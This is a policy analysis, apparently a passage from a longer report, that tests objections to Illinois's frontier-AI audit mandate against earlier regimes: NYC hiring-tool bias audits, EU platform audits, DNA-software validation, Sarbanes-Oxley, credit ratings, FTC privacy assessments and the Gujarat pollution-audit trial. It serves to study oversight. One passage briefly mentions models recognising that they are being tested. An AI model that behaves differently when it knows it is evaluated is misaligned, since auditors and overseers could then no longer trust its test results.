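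NetChoice was therefore right about model evaluations but largely wrong about the check that Illinois requires, which mostly covers documents and controls. Auditors can know how to check whether an AI company kept a promise even without a common standard for auditing AI companies. Nobody has agreed on such a standard, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators.

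Some people conclude from the same evidence that process checks are mature because they avoid the hard question of whether the tests could detect the danger. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran every promised test without answering it, which is another example of means–ends decoupling. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. For a frontier developer, the minimum might well be an old test that its models are sure to pass.

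A governance audit can partly close this gap. An auditor who couldn't design a better hacking test can still check whether the developer set a date for reviewing its tests, replaced those that had stopped working, measured how often its models recognized that they were being tested, and had outsiders try to beat its results. Auditors can use mature methods for these checks because they concern process. But the checks help only if the framework or the law requires these steps and someone knows of better tests for the developer to adopt, which may not yet be the case for rare and hidden harms.

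## What audits of algorithms and platforms under existing laws show

Auditors in Illinois won't start until 2028. Until then, the nearest evidence comes from mandatory audits of hiring tools in New York City, large online platforms in the EU and DNA-analysis programs in American crime laboratories. The EU has also postponed a set of AI duties, which helps to show what happens when a law is passed before the technical standards it relies on are ready.

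### New York City's formula for hiring tools

Since 5 July 2023, employers in New York City may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Under Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021, employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the world's first requiring bias audits of commercial algorithms.

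The city fixed its method far more precisely than Illinois did. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. These rows come from an example in the rule:

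| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Most selected group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 555 of 1,181 | 47.0% | Men, 48.0% | 0.98 |
| Black applicants | 170 of 390 | 43.6% | White applicants, 51.7% | 0.84 |
| Native American women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | White men, 52.2% | 0.79 |

American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The ratio is also unstable for small groups. In the last row, selecting one more Native American woman would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

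When a tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss the bias that matters most. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if men have the 20 highest scores and the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, no woman gets an interview. An auditor could add a calculation for the top 20, but the rule doesn't require employers to pay for one.

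According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave the rest of the audit largely up to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What employers did

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

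The researchers couldn't turn these counts into a rate of law-breaking, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an employer publishes nothing and outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law.

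The audits that employers published looked reassuring, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

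Selective publication could easily explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 employers with good results publish them and only two of the others do, 96% of the published reports will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

Employers have a reason to hide poor audit results. A poor impact ratio is useful evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which can be far more expensive than New York City's penalties. Wright and colleagues put those penalties at no more than $547,500 a year. Under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on an audit's outcome, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In December 2025, New York State amended its human rights law to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. The amendment gives an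 employer with a bad audit more reason to fix the tool, but also to hide the result.

The law did change some behaviour. One company told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. It is unknown whether its applicants are better off, because nobody has to audit the people who screen them instead.

### What the city's regulator missed

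Employers who kept quiet faced little risk of enforcement by the city. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcing New York City's AI hiring law. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real and included the one the department had found, the department had caught about 6% of them.

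Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and the way employers published the results. Their firm sells these audits, so it gains if enforcement gets stricter. The 32 names came from published lists of companies that had posted audits, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing, who probably commit most of the violations.

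Most of these failures were mundane. DLA Piper reports that when the department decided whether a company might have broken the law, it didn't use its own enforcement workbook or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of them never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

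It is less clear how much of this was due to the law itself. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. The department has since accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found.

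### Was the formula to blame?

People sometimes cite Local Law 144 as proof that early audit mandates fail because the methods aren't ready. Most of what went wrong had other causes:

| What went wrong | Main cause | Would a better audit method fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decided that the law didn't cover their tools | Discretion over scope | No |
| Employers paid for audits but didn't publish them | Fear of lawsuits and weak enforcement | No |
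| The department missed most of the potential violations | Weak enforcement | No |
| Employers didn't have to respond to a bad result | The law itself | No |
| Auditors left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were small | Too little data | Only partly |
| The ratio for scoring tools ignores who gets the top scores | The method | Yes |

The impact ratio is a mature method. The department took it from federal guidelines that date from 1978, and two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. The city's experience therefore suggests that a mandate can fail even with a mature method, but it is poor evidence that immature methods ruin mandates.

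One audit firm's experience gives some support to claim 2, that a mandate makes today's methods the standard. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their firm, Eticas, adapted its broader method to the law's requirements and built the result into compliance software. They report problems with the law's metrics, its data requirements and the groups it covers. If claim 2 is right, we would expect auditors to sell the prescribed method even when they know a broader one, as Eticas does, but a single firm is weak evidence.

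Other legislatures have not simply copied New York City's formula, so any lock-in of the city's method is local. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut based parts of its new AI law on the city's but requires employers to notify people about hiring tools instead of auditing them. Illinois's separate law on AI in employment bans discriminatory effects and requires notice.

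The rule's history also gives some support to claim 3, that methods are replaced too slowly. In the first draft, the ratio for scoring tools compared the average scores of two groups, according to JD Supra. That ratio depended on the scoring scale. Averages of 60 and 70 give a ratio of 0.86, but if the vendor adds 100 points to every score, the ratio rises to 0.94 even though the applicants' ranking stays the same. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection replaced this measure with one based on the median in a second draft three months later. It doesn't appear to have revised the formula since. Its listing, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still gives the version that took effect in July 2023.

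A critic could reasonably call this avoidable lock-in, because comparing groups at the employer's actual cut-off would be an easy improvement. But many employers use scores without a fixed cut-off, so the department may have had a reason to prefer the median. The gap could also mean that nobody at the department was working on the rule, which would fit how it handled complaints.

The Cornell sample supports Claim 4 less well than it first seems to, because most employers in it published no audit. Among those that did, the researchers couldn't tell whether discrimination had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

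Claim 5 is unresolved for the same reason. False assurance probably did little harm here, because ordinary applicants are unlikely to have seen the reports, but an audit that nobody reads can't do much good either. Even the students, who had been trained to look for the documents, often failed to find them after clicking through 17 to 19 pages of an employer's website.

Illinois should have less trouble with employers' preferred way of avoiding the city's law, because its own law applies according to training compute and revenue, which a company can't change by describing its internal procedures differently. The city's other problems could easily recur, especially if nobody at the state has the time and expertise to check the auditors' work.

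### Audits of large platforms in Europe

European auditors have a much broader job. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. This resembles the Illinois arrangement because the company writes its own risk assessment and an outsider then checks it.

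The detailed rules that the European Commission adopted for these audits in 2023 specify their form more than their content. An auditor has to analyse the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, gather enough evidence for a high level of confidence, and give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, but mostly chooses which tests to run. Claim 2 is therefore weak if it is about the text of the law. A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion must publish a plan for carrying out the auditor's recommendations, or explain why it won't. New York City has no such requirement.

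The standard could still come from the auditors. Terzis and colleagues, who warned that large audit firms would standardise the field, point out that a law giving certain firms the authority to audit also lets them settle questions that researchers and politicians had left open. One such question is how to audit an algorithm that changes every week. An accounting firm might settle it by checking whether an engineer approved each change, because its staff already know how to do that. Other firms could then copy the approach because regulators had accepted it once, and it would become locked in through training and expectations.

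Their argument draws on what companies told regulators in consultations and on the services audit firms advertise. They presented it in June 2024, months before the first audit reports came out, so it is a forecast. It would be right if the tests in successive reports became more alike while researchers were finding better ones, and wrong if specialist firms kept winning contracts and their methods spread.

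Auditors are hard to judge by comparing their opinions, because each platform hires its own auditor. A platform with many negative opinions may have behaved worse than others or hired a stricter firm. Only a second audit of the same platform would show which explanation is right.

A better test is to compare an auditor's opinion with what the Commission later finds about the same duty, but the best-known case is a poor one. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its obstruction of researchers who wanted data. It had announced its preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared, so an auditor who reached the same conclusions could have been following the Commission's lead. A much better case would be a breach that the Commission began to suspect only after an auditor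 had signed off.

The Digital Services Act limits one of the dangers behind claim 5, because the audit isn't the only outside check. The Commission can investigate a platform whatever the auditor concluded. The Act also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks themselves, and Terzis and colleagues note that Britain's Online Safety Act has no direct equivalent. A weak audit is less likely to displace other checks if those checks have their own legal basis. But they still need staff and money, and a government that wants to save either might use the audits to justify cuts.

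### Audits that met a standard and missed its purpose

The clearest evidence for claim 4 comes from crime laboratories. When a sample from a crime scene contains DNA from several people, laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the DNA results link a suspect to the sample. A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as they are if an unknown person did. The developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

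A laboratory has to test the software on known samples before using it in real cases, mainly to find out where it stops being reliable. The software might work well for two-person mixtures, for instance, but fail for five-person mixtures with very little DNA. Judges in at least two federal cases have excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

Since 2020 a national standard called ASB 018 has set requirements for this testing. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, compared it with five test reports, which they treat as audits, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. All five could be read as meeting the standard, yet they repeatedly fell short of what it was for:

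| What the standard was meant to achieve | What the reports contained |
|---|---|
| Limits on the software's use, based on the failures that testing revealed | None of the five set such limits |
| A test of the software together with the analyst who uses it | Two reports gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst has to estimate |
| A comparison with targets set in advance | Maryland found false negative rates of up to 16% and called the performance "as expected", without having stated a target |
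| Enough samples to give a robust result | Maryland tested the consistency of repeated runs on one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples |

In one of the New York reports, analysts underestimated the number of contributors for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then wrongly reported evidence against some true contributors. A laboratory that enters the correct number will never see these errors.

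Jin and colleagues trace this to the way the standard is written. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and, separately, to evaluate the analyst's inputs. A laboratory can meet the first requirement by measuring errors with perfect inputs, and the second by changing the inputs and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It can therefore comply with both without anyone knowing how often the software is wrong when an analyst makes a mistake. The standard also requires laboratories to test "sufficient" samples but doesn't define the word or make the laboratory define it.

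These five reports are limited evidence. The researchers chose the most permissive reading of each requirement to find out what the standard allows, and a strict assessor might have failed some of the reports. Only Maryland claimed to comply with the standard. All five came from a voluntary archive, and the researchers expect about 100 such reports to exist. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this kind of evidence. The laboratories were testing their own use of the software, sometimes apparently with the developer's help, so these weren't independent audits of the kind that Illinois requires.

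Three of the reports were finished before the standard came out, so those laboratories can't have been gaming it. But this makes the standard look worse, because it can't require much if work done years earlier already satisfies it. Legislators can test a draft audit mandate the same way, by checking which of developers' current practices would fail it. If none would, the audit can still catch developers who abandon those practices, but it won't push anyone to do better.

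On claims 2 and 3, the standard was too vague to lock in a method. The reports still resemble each other closely, which the researchers attribute to an older set of guidelines and a template that the developers of STRmix supply. Common practice therefore seems to have come from the company whose product was being tested, and the loose standard didn't change it. The standard advises laboratories to review earlier work, but the three with older reports didn't upload new versions after 2020. This suggests that laboratories are slow to replace old tests, though they could have updated them without adding the new versions to the archive, which is voluntary.

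The study also offers better evidence of false assurance than New York City's hiring law does, because somebody relied on these audits. In one federal case, a judge counted compliance with this standard and another set of guidelines in favour of letting a jury see the software's results. That doesn't show that the results were wrong, but if a report can comply without finding where the software fails, compliance is weak evidence that it worked on the sample in question. For the critics' argument about frontier AI, a judge who counts compliance as evidence of reliability is a more worrying precedent than an employer who publishes nothing, because everyone can see when an audit hasn't been published.

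### Moving a duty before it starts

The EU's AI Act tests a different worry, that legislators can't change a date they set too early. The Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. For some of these systems, an outside "notified body" has to check the documents that show compliance. The easiest way for companies to show compliance is to follow technical standards written by European standards bodies. The Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but they were late.

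Most of the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of the lock-in objection, that a premature duty can't be changed once it becomes law. New York City also postponed Local Law 144 twice before enforcing it, and New York State dropped its frontier audit duty within months. Legislators and regulators can evidently postpone a deadline when companies complain that they aren't ready.

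It is much weaker evidence about claim 3, because in all of these cases the change came before anyone had carried out an audit under the law. Companies also tend to welcome a later deadline, but a stricter audit method that replaces a familiar one would probably get less support.

Postponement also has drawbacks. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money sooner than they had to, which rewards those that waited. People whom a high-risk system treats unfairly will go without most of the Act's protections for another 16 months. Tying a duty to unfinished standards may also give companies an incentive to delay the standards, and some of the people who write them work for companies that would have to follow them. Technical standards are often late even when nobody delays them, so this doesn't mean that anyone stalled on purpose.

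The EU case partly supports critics who want Illinois to wait. It shows that a legislature can wait for standards, but not yet that waiting produces better ones. That will be easier to judge after December 2027, a month before auditors in Illinois are due to start. The Illinois start date doesn't depend on a standard being finished, so it will stay the same unless the legislature changes it.

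## What older audit and inspection regimes show

Lawmakers who postponed or repealed AI audit duties did so before any auditor had worked under those duties. Older regimes show what happens after audit firms have trained staff in a method and companies have built departments around it.

### An audit standard that lasted three years

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under Section 404, the managers of a listed company report every year on its controls over financial reporting, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls. One such control is a rule that the employee who sets up a new supplier can't also approve payments to it. Section 404 is a close precedent for the Illinois duty, because the auditor checks processes that the company designed for itself. (It wasn't the first time Congress moved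 early: the securities acts of 1933 and 1934 also preceded settled auditing standards, which American accountants adopted only in the late 1940s.)

The Act left the audit method to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its first attempt at one, Auditing Standard No. 2 of 2004, was very prescriptive. Every year, auditors had to follow a transaction from start to finish through each major process. They also had to gather the main evidence themselves instead of relying on the company's internal auditors, and give a separate opinion on how well managers had done their own assessment.

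Companies soon complained about the expense. In 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had estimated that the managers' part would cost an average company about $91,000 a year. Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, then surveyed 217 companies and put the average first-year total at $4.36 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey covered mostly large companies, included auditors' fees and came from people who wanted a lighter standard. Even so, the SEC probably badly underestimated the burden.

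The PCAOB proposed a replacement in December 2006, and the SEC approved it on 25 July 2007 (PCAOB, 2007). Auditing Standard No. 5 told auditors to concentrate on the accounts where a serious error was most likely, let them use more of the company's own testing, and dropped the separate opinion on the managers' assessment. The SEC wanted more accurate financial reports and fewer unnecessary costs, especially for smaller companies (SEC, 2007). The PCAOB made the new standard compulsory for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2007, three years after the old one first applied.

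SEC staff found in 2009 that the average yearly cost of complying had fallen 19%, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway as companies got used to the work.

This is good evidence against claim 3, that auditors and regulators replace methods too slowly. The old standard had legal force, and thousands of auditors had trained in it, yet it lasted only three years. But the companies paying for the audits wanted the change because it saved them money.

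The same board was much slower when no powerful group was unhappy with a rule. In April 2003 it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as "interim" rules until it could review them. One of these, from the early 1990s, covered confirmations, in which an auditor asks a bank or a customer to verify a balance. The board proposed a new version in 2010 but didn't finish it, and replaced the standard only in 2023. The board also gave up on making companies change audit firms periodically, which was meant to make auditors less dependent on any one client. It consulted on the idea in 2011, but companies and audit firms objected and the House of Representatives voted to forbid it.

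An expensive and annoying audit method may therefore disappear quickly, while a cheap one that misses faults could last for decades. The lock-in objection is mostly about the second kind. A frontier developer would have little reason to complain about an easy audit, and the people the audit failed to protect might not know it was easy.

### Do audits of internal controls find weak controls?

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) studied auditors' own records from early Section 404 audits. Auditors, rather than company staff, had found about three-quarters of the weaknesses that the companies had not yet fixed. Companies therefore learned things from the audits that they hadn't known, which is a good sign under check 11. But these records can't include weaknesses that nobody found.

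Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts because weak controls had let errors through. Only about a third of these companies had reported a weakness while the errors were happening. If we treat that as the detection rate and keep the earlier made-up assumptions, a clean opinion lowers the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 16%. The true detection rate could be higher, because some auditors and managers may have found a weakness but decided it wasn't serious enough to report.

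The PCAOB also inspects completed audits. In 2010 its inspectors reviewed 309 audits by eight large firms and found that in 15% of them the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. The figure was 22% the following year. Inspectors tend to pick difficult audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. The board listed poor use of the new standard's risk-based approach among the likely causes, which suggests that the more flexible standard made it easier for auditors to do too little work.

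These audits may still be worth having. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares never had to get the auditor's opinion. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that such companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because of weaknesses they left unfixed. The estimate depends on a statistical guess at how many companies had undisclosed weaknesses. If the estimate is roughly right, an audit that missed many faults was better than none, which counts against claim 5.

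### Credit ratings in federal rules

Credit ratings support the lock-in objection much better. A credit rating is a private agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began letting brokerage firms hold less capital against bonds that "nationally recognized" agencies had rated highly. The SEC didn't define the term, but it gave the status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

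Other regulators and Congress then adopted the idea for banks, money-market funds and other investors. Each new rule made a recognised rating more valuable to borrowers and made it harder for a new agency to establish itself. An agency could hardly become nationally recognised until investors used its ratings, but many investors had little use for ratings that regulators didn't recognise. The SEC admitted only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the total back to three by the end of 2000.

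Regulators had some warning before the housing market collapsed. In 1999 the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that credit rating agencies prospered by selling what he called regulatory licences, whether or not their ratings gave investors new information. The official inquiry into the financial crisis later found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its highest grade, AAA, in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

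In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave every federal agency a year to review its rules, and told them to replace references to ratings with some other standard of creditworthiness. Removing the references took much longer:

| Federal rule | When regulators adopted the removal | Years after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds that national banks may buy | 2012 | 2 |
| Bank capital | 2013 | 3 |
| Capital of brokerage firms (the 1975 rule) | 2013 | 3 |
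| Money-market funds | 2015 | 5 |
| Trading during a securities offering | 2023 | 13 |

The 1975 rule relied on ratings for 38 years. The removal is still only partial, because Dodd-Frank didn't apply to state insurance regulators or private investment contracts, and both still use ratings. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy in its emergency programme. The same three agencies still issue more than 90% of all outstanding ratings.

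Part of the delay was reasonable, since nobody had an equally cheap measure to replace ratings. Brokerage firms now judge creditworthiness themselves and may still consult the agencies. To that extent, the lock-in was unavoidable. But regulators didn't need a better measure to avoid giving a few agencies a privileged position.

The two financial cases differ mainly in where the method was written down. One board could rewrite Auditing Standard No. 2, while credit ratings were written into many rules that belonged to several agencies. Frontier AI audits could become hard to change, as credit ratings did, if insurers, government buyers and other states began to accept a clean Illinois opinion as proof of safety. Each of them would then have to change its own rules before a better kind of audit could replace the existing one.

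### Privacy assessments based on the company's word

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused Google and Facebook of misleading people about privacy. Settlements finalized in 2011 and 2012 required each company to run a privacy programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years for 20 years. FTC officials expected demanding audits. One said that an audit might take six months and that the agency didn't want auditors who would rubber-stamp a company's procedures.

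Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* that the assessments turned out much weaker. Google's assessment covered seven points, including that the company had a written privacy programme, employees working on it, and a process for assessing risks. The assessor needed only some evidence for each point, and a published privacy policy and training for some employees counted.

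Both companies had chosen an attestation, a type of audit in which managers state that their controls work and the auditor checks that statement against criteria the managers selected. Gray quotes a security specialist who compares this to a high jumper designing the bar. Another specialist says an assessor would check whether the company has a strong password policy, while a real security audit would try to set up an account with a weak password.

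The accounting profession already had detailed privacy criteria that both companies could have used, so immature methods weren't the problem. Gray found that the companies had used their own lists instead. The FTC's order allowed this because it required only procedures that the profession generally accepted, and the profession recommended but did not require its detailed criteria. The Illinois Act also uses the phrase "generally accepted", which could turn out to be just as undemanding there.

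Gray's paper is a draft and relies on heavily redacted reports. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Gray had worked at the FTC and was by then at DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. But the IAPP makes the same criticism of these assessments.

Google's first assessment covered a period in which, according to the FTC, Google misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC fined Google $22.5 million for this in 2012, but Gray found no mention of it in the public version of the assessment.

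### What Facebook's auditor reported

The better-known failure involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users from the developer of a personality quiz. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked with "sufficient effectiveness" throughout the two years ending 11 February 2017, according to the Associated Press's *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) notes that Facebook had already learned in 2015 that the developer had sold the data.

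This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks, because the developer collected most of the data in 2014, before the period that the 2017 report covered. PwC's opinion might have been accurate if Facebook had tightened its controls since then. Still, a privacy audit covering the year in which a company learns of such a leak ought to examine the company's response.

An earlier assessment by PwC examined how Facebook supervised device manufacturers that built their own Facebook apps, and found little evidence that Facebook checked what they said about privacy settings. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook then replaced the control, so that manufacturers no longer had to validate their compliance and only had to agree to Facebook's data use policy. PwC listed no exceptions when it tested the new control, so Facebook cleared a finding of a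 real fault by changing the criteria.

That is the clearest real example of a company responding to a bad audit by promising less, which developers in Illinois could also do. But Illinois frameworks are public, whereas PwC's report was confidential. Outsiders saw a redacted copy only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, requested it under freedom of information law.

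Facebook's assessments did not completely mislead the FTC. In emails that EPIC (2018) obtained, FTC staff complained that the 2015 assessment didn't show how Facebook had dealt with the privacy effects of companies it had bought. They had similar concerns about the 2017 assessment, so the gap evidently remained after they noticed it. In another case, false assurance influenced a commissioner. Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from the FTC's 2015 action against LifeLock, an identity-protection company. As Gray summarises it, she thought the FTC shouldn't fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

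In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. Its assessor must now do independent sampling and testing, may not rely mainly on what managers say, and needs the FTC's approval. These requirements were available from the start, but the FTC got them only after seven years and a scandal. This supports claims 3 and 4.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The evidence discussed so far is retrospective, but researchers ran an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's high court had required highly polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, despite rules that otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

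Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers chose about half the plants at random for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

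Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at plants in both groups. The percentages in this table come from the study's estimates for all pollutants together:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visits | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of the auditors' clean readings that were wrong, at minimum | 34% | 8% |

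The auditors' reports were especially misleading on dust from boiler chimneys. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while repeat visits showed that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where they had been assigned at random, so incompetence doesn't explain the difference. Immature methods don't explain it either, because both groups of auditors used the same instruments and procedures. The systems differed in whom the auditors had to please, and a critic who blames a failed audit on immature methods should first rule out that pressure. Credit ratings may have the same problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by borrowers and one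 by investors, whose grades differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

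Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's pattern of penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit.

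The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform produced benefits of $7,300 per plant and cost $1,300. They couldn't test its four parts separately. The bonus for accuracy probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began. The parts also support one another. Without repeat visits, for instance, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still make up readings.

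### After the trial

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it didn't take effect until January 2015 because the high court had to agree first. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that software now assigns the auditors and the plants pay a fixed fee. But as of 2019, the regulator hadn't introduced the on-site repeat visits, and officials were checking the reports themselves. 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this.

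Gujarat adopted the cheaper parts of the reform but left out the part that lets a regulator measure how often auditors are wrong. Without that part, nobody knows whether the reform still works as it did in the trial.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but kept their old rules, under which companies certify their own compliance. India's national environmental audit rules of 2025 do provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. The original system ran for 19 years even though the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought it produced unreliable information. This case strongly supports claim 3 and shows that a legislature can write a much better rule once someone has tested one.

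### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which let researchers compare them with similar employers that it could have picked but didn't. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 others.

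Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that inspected employers had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than employers that were not inspected. The researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness. The inspections apparently made workplaces safer without the economic damage that critics of regulation often predict.

The fall in injuries counts against claim 4, because inspections that were merely a ritual wouldn't have reduced them. But these were government inspections, not audits that companies bought. The inspectors didn't rely on the employer for pay, could examine machines rather than documents about them, and could issue fines. Together with the Gujarat trial, the study suggests that outside checks can reduce harm when the checker is independent and the company expects consequences. It provides little evidence about lock-in, because safety equipment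 such as a saw guard doesn't become obsolete in 18 months.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The pollution and injury studies could show that checking worked because someone could measure the harm. A second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney, and insurers record injury claims. Catastrophes from frontier AI are too rare to test audits this way. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, there would be one catastrophe per decade on average. An audit that halved the risk would be a huge success, but it would take many decades of data to notice the difference.

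Frontier AI also has few similar firms to compare. The California study covered 818 workplaces and the Gujarat study covered 473 plants, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a state assigned a new audit system to four developers and left four others alone, one unusual company could determine the result. The companies would also copy each other's safeguards, making the two groups even harder to compare.

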